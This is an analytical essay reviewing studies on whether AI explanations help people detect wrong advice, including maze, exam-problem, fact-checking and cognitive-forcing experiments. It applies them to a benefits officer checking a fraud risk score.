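An explanation is most likely to help people reject wrong advice if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem themselves. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer in this way. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, so readers still have to work out whether the answer is correct.

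### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. If an AI only reports that there is a way through, a person can either believe it or search the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching.

This would be useful even with a poor AI. Suppose a problem has many possible answers, and a person accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise solves the problem herself. If the AI is right in a share p of cases and her own accuracy is h, then

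accuracy = p + (1 − p)h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the less accurate person would reach 90%.

Whether an explanation lets people check an AI's answer depends on the task as well as the format. People can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a reliable encyclopedia. To check whether a reviewer liked a film, they need more than highlighted praise, because criticism may come later in the review.

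A list of the weights behind a risk forecast helps even less in telling right advice from wrong. It can show a judge that a defendant's age and earlier arrests raised his score, but nobody can yet check whether he will be arrested again. If 30 of every 100 defendants with the same record are rearrested, and the AI predicts that none will be, 30 of its predictions will be wrong. Because all 100 defendants have the same record, no explanation drawn from it can show which predictions those are.

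Fok and Weld therefore object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. They would call it appropriate for a person to follow the AI whenever, given what she knew at the time, it was more likely than she was to be right. This matters for the experiments on bail and lending, because some of the advice people followed in them was wrong by chance, and nobody could have spotted the error.

An explanation can still reveal a gross mistake, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a right one, which may lead the reader to reject it. Second, a reader who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

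They support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The five successes also came from trivia, other question-answering tasks and mazes, which differ from bail decisions in many ways besides how easy they are to check. To count as a success, the person and the AI together had to do better than either alone, so an explanation that improved accuracy slightly could still count as a failure.

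### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them little reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

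They tested the idea in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Highlighting the route did not detectably change how often people followed wrong suggestions in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, though the researchers had expected an improvement in the 25 by 25 mazes. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the highlighted route followed wrong suggestions less often and were right more often.

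Whether an explanation helped also depended on how much effort it took to read. When it described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

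One version turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each. The design would also be hard to copy in a real system, because software that could detect the walls would not have suggested the route. Some errors in an office are easier to mark. For example, software can flag that two records disagree even if it can't determine which is right.

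These studies are good evidence that the effort of checking advice affects how much people rely on it, at least when the answer is certain and anyone can recognise a mistake. For a benefits officer, much of that effort goes into finding the evidence. If she needs five minutes to find a council letter in another system, checking one letter for each of 40 claims would take more than three hours. A link to the letter beside the score could help her more than a better description of the model.

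### When people cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied the opposite situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

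Each participant saw a language model's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long working text it produces before answering, and the third saw a short summary of that text. For the fourth group, a second model wrote reasons why each answer was right, and for the fifth, it wrote reasons for and against each answer.

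The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This measures people's reliance on the answers, not how much they said they trusted them.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
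| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, and people who saw the reasoning trace made as many correct judgements as those who saw reasons for and against. These figures do not support the paper's conclusions that reasoning traces and one-sided reasons increased false trust, and that only reasons for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

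One-sided reasons made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while reasons for and against made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This difference is better supported but still uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about as large as its standard error, and chance could easily have produced it. The rise in accepted right answers with the reasoning trace is about 2.2 standard errors, which would just pass the usual significance test if it were the only comparison.

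The best format also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an AI were right 80% of the time, and people accepted its right answers and its wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge 69% of its answers correctly with the reasoning trace and 65% with reasons for and against. They would judge 80% correctly by accepting every answer. So giving reasons for and against is most useful when the AI is unreliable, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

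Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. This table gives the share of correct judgements, with false trust in brackets.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
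| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Reasons for the answer | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Reasons for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, although some percentages in that column could come from as few as 13 judgements. Those who might have solved the problem did best with reasons for and against. Those who could not solve it did slightly better with the reasoning trace, and did barely better than chance when they read only reasons in favour.

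The table divides people by how well they knew the problem, not by how much they knew about AI. A non-specialist official may know the problem very well, and so does not necessarily belong in the last column. An experienced benefits officer is probably closest to the middle column, because she could often judge a claim correctly given an hour. A recruit, or an officer moved from another department, may be closer to the last.

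Asking people whether an explanation helped would have been a poor way to choose between the formats. Participants called the one-sided reasons helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other format. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer more often (87% of the time, against 36% when they did not find it helpful) but judged it correctly less often (56% against 67%).

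The reasons against an answer can also be uninformative. In one example in the paper, the AI's answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make in the calculation without claiming that the AI made any of them. Participants could do little with such a list. A warning that the score would be too high if the address record were out of date would help the officer more, because she can check the record.

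### Evidence beside the answer

In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, each participant saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents it had used, which participants could click to open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Instead of an explanation, a third group saw a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

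In the fact-checking experiment, participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, a gap of 38 percentage points before rounding. In the experiment with exam problems, the gap was at most 21 points. The tasks differ too much to attribute the larger gap entirely to the documents. Every participant in the fact-checking experiment also had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them.

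The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used the verdict (p = 0.16), whether it was right or wrong. But only 55% and 57% of participants in the two groups with explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Reading the explanation seems to have replaced some checking, as it may have done for the hospital planners, without clearly harming people's choices. The explanations quoted the documents, so a reader could sometimes see a mismatch without opening both.

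Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which only 10 to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. The participants may have read more because checking was easy, though being explicitly asked to judge claims may also have made them more careful.

Participants who reported more trust in the AI used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43). They also said they used the explanations more (0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Some explained that they had turned to the documents because they distrusted the system. Since the researchers measured trust at the end, people could also have lost trust after finding that the documents contradicted the AI.

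The paper reports a positive correlation overall between trust and use of the AI's verdicts, and a negative one within each of the three groups. This can happen only if the groups' averages differ greatly, yet the groups did not differ detectably in trust or in use of the verdicts. One set of figures therefore probably has the wrong sign. The participants' comments fit the positive correlation better, but it needs correcting or confirming before anyone relies on it.

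Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was respectable. An officer might similarly give too much weight to an income record because it lists exact amounts, even if the income is someone else's.

### Making people think before they follow the advice

An agency could make it harder to follow advice without thinking, instead of making the advice easier to check. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers. Participants either answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

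The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose the best replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. All three designs included an explanation with the advice. The researchers compared them with having no AI and with showing the advice and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
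|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to find the ingredient, although they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. With an AI that is right three quarters of the time, the averages imply that when the AI was right, those forced to think found the ingredient in about 67% of cases, compared with 72% for those who saw everything at once. They apparently rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

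Palod and colleagues cite a later experiment on language models by Bo and colleagues (2025), which similarly found that several interventions reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on the advice when they should. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review also asked people for a decision first, so an agency should not expect that step to make up for a weak explanation.

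A 30-second wait on each of 40 claims would add 20 minutes to an officer's day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences could have been due to chance. The study found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it gives no reason to prefer the wait to the other two.

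Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the ingredient, but only those who enjoy mental effort also got the whole answer right significantly more often (11% against 2%). In an agency, the design might therefore be most helpful to staff who already check carefully.

Asking officers to decide before they see the score could also remove one of its benefits. In the Colorado child protection trial, the score may have helped by sparing social workers the effort of piecing together old records, which it couldn't do if they saw it only after finishing that work. An agency could instead ask officers to decide first on only a random sample of claims, which would also show how often officers and the model disagree.

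### Matching the explanation to the task

Cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991, is a more general account of when a presentation helps. As Haag describes it, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information in front of them. They can use the information directly if it suits the task, but otherwise they have to translate it first, which takes effort and can introduce mistakes.

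In the mazes, the highlighted route and the written directions contained the same steps, but only the highlighted route reduced overreliance, because readers had to translate the written directions into positions in the maze. Whether a format helps also depends on the question, since the same highlighting suits only one of the two examples, Einstein's birthplace and the film review.

Cognitive fit and the simpler idea that people avoid effort both predict the maze result, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Haag found that no type of explanation was clearly better than the others, but this does not establish that fit matters. Each type may suit different tasks, or the type may make little difference on any task. A proper test would have researchers predict which format suits which task and then try every format on every task.

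Even so, the theory is useful because an agency applying it has to specify the task an explanation is for. An officer deciding which record to open first can use an attribution, because it shows the inputs that mattered most. If she wants to know whether correcting one record would change the referral, a counterfactual is more useful. Neither helps her much in deciding whether the claimant has been overpaid.

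### An outdated address record

Suppose the claimant with a score of 40 never moved. A clerk entered another tenant's three moves under her name. The council corrected the register in April, but the model still uses a copy from March. The officer can open the current register in about a minute.

| What the officer sees | Could it help her find the error? |
|---|---|
| Score only | Nothing directs her to the register. |
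| Feature attribution | "Address changes +10" gives her a reason to open it. |
| Counterfactual | It gives the same reason and shows that the referral depends on the moves. |
| Similar past cases | The software chose them using the false moves, so they make the score look more reasonable. |
| Readable points model | She can open the register and recalculate the score herself: 40 − 10 = 30. |
| Paragraph by a language model | "Several recent moves" directs her to the register but presents the error as a fact. |
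| Address entries with their source and date | She can see that the copy is from March and compare it with the current register. |

The last row makes the error easiest to find, although it doesn't explain the model. The agency could also have the software mark any claim where the two versions of the register differ. These marks would work like the blue line in the maze, except that the software could add them without determining which version was correct.

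Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's accuracy about the model matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. An explanation that prompted the officer to check the register would be useful to her even if it misdescribed how the model combined the inputs. It would not be adequate for a letter to the claimant, who is entitled to the reasons that actually led to the investigation.

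The officer would not see other errors in any row. If people who move often are no more likely to be overpaid than anyone else, the ten points are a mistake even when the moves are real, and the officer cannot discover this from one claim. Analysts could discover it by comparing scores with the results of investigations into randomly chosen claims. The officer still has to supply any facts the model never had, which may be why experience helped people notice wrong suggestions in the experiment by Janssen and colleagues.

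Finding the error in the register doesn't show that the claim is correct either. If one route through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, correcting the score to 30 removes the agency's reason for suggesting a closer look, but the 15 points for undeclared income remain, and the officer still has to decide whether to ask the claimant for her payslips.
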